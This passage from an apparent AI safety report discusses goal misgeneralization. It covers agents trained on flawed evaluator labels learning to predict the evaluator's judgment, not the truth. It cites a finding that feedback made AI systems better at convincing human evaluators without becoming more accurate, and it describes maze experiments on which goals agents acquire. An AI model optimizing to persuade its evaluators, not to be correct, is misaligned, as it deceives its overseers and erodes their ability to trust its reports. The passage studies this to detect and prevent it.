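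Adding the difficult code to the training set can make things worse. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the network can learn, a network that reports the truth loses reward whenever the engineer is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent optimal under such training predicts the evaluator's judgment. The cases that separate the two goals here reward the proxy, whereas in CoinRun they rewarded the right goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

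*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to look for such failures. Developers would choose several proxies, each for one aspect of what they want, train an agent on some, and test whether its success extends to the rest. This could expose an agent that has learned to satisfy only the proxies used in training. The test would be less informative if all the proxies shared a flaw, for instance because the same engineer had supplied every label.

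When the training environments are consistent with several goals, the learner's inductive bias and training history determine which one it acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then let the agents choose between two objects at a time, using 276 different pairs.

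The agents chose fairly consistently, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. A forecaster could therefore predict the agents' behavior by treating them as optimizers, provided the objective was inferred from their choices outside training. Knowing the goal of the latest training stage was not enough, because the agents still valued features of the object they had first learned to reach.

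These agents generally favored shape over color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Both teams used similar networks and the same learning algorithm, so knowing those details isn't enough to assume that a preference found in one maze will hold in another.
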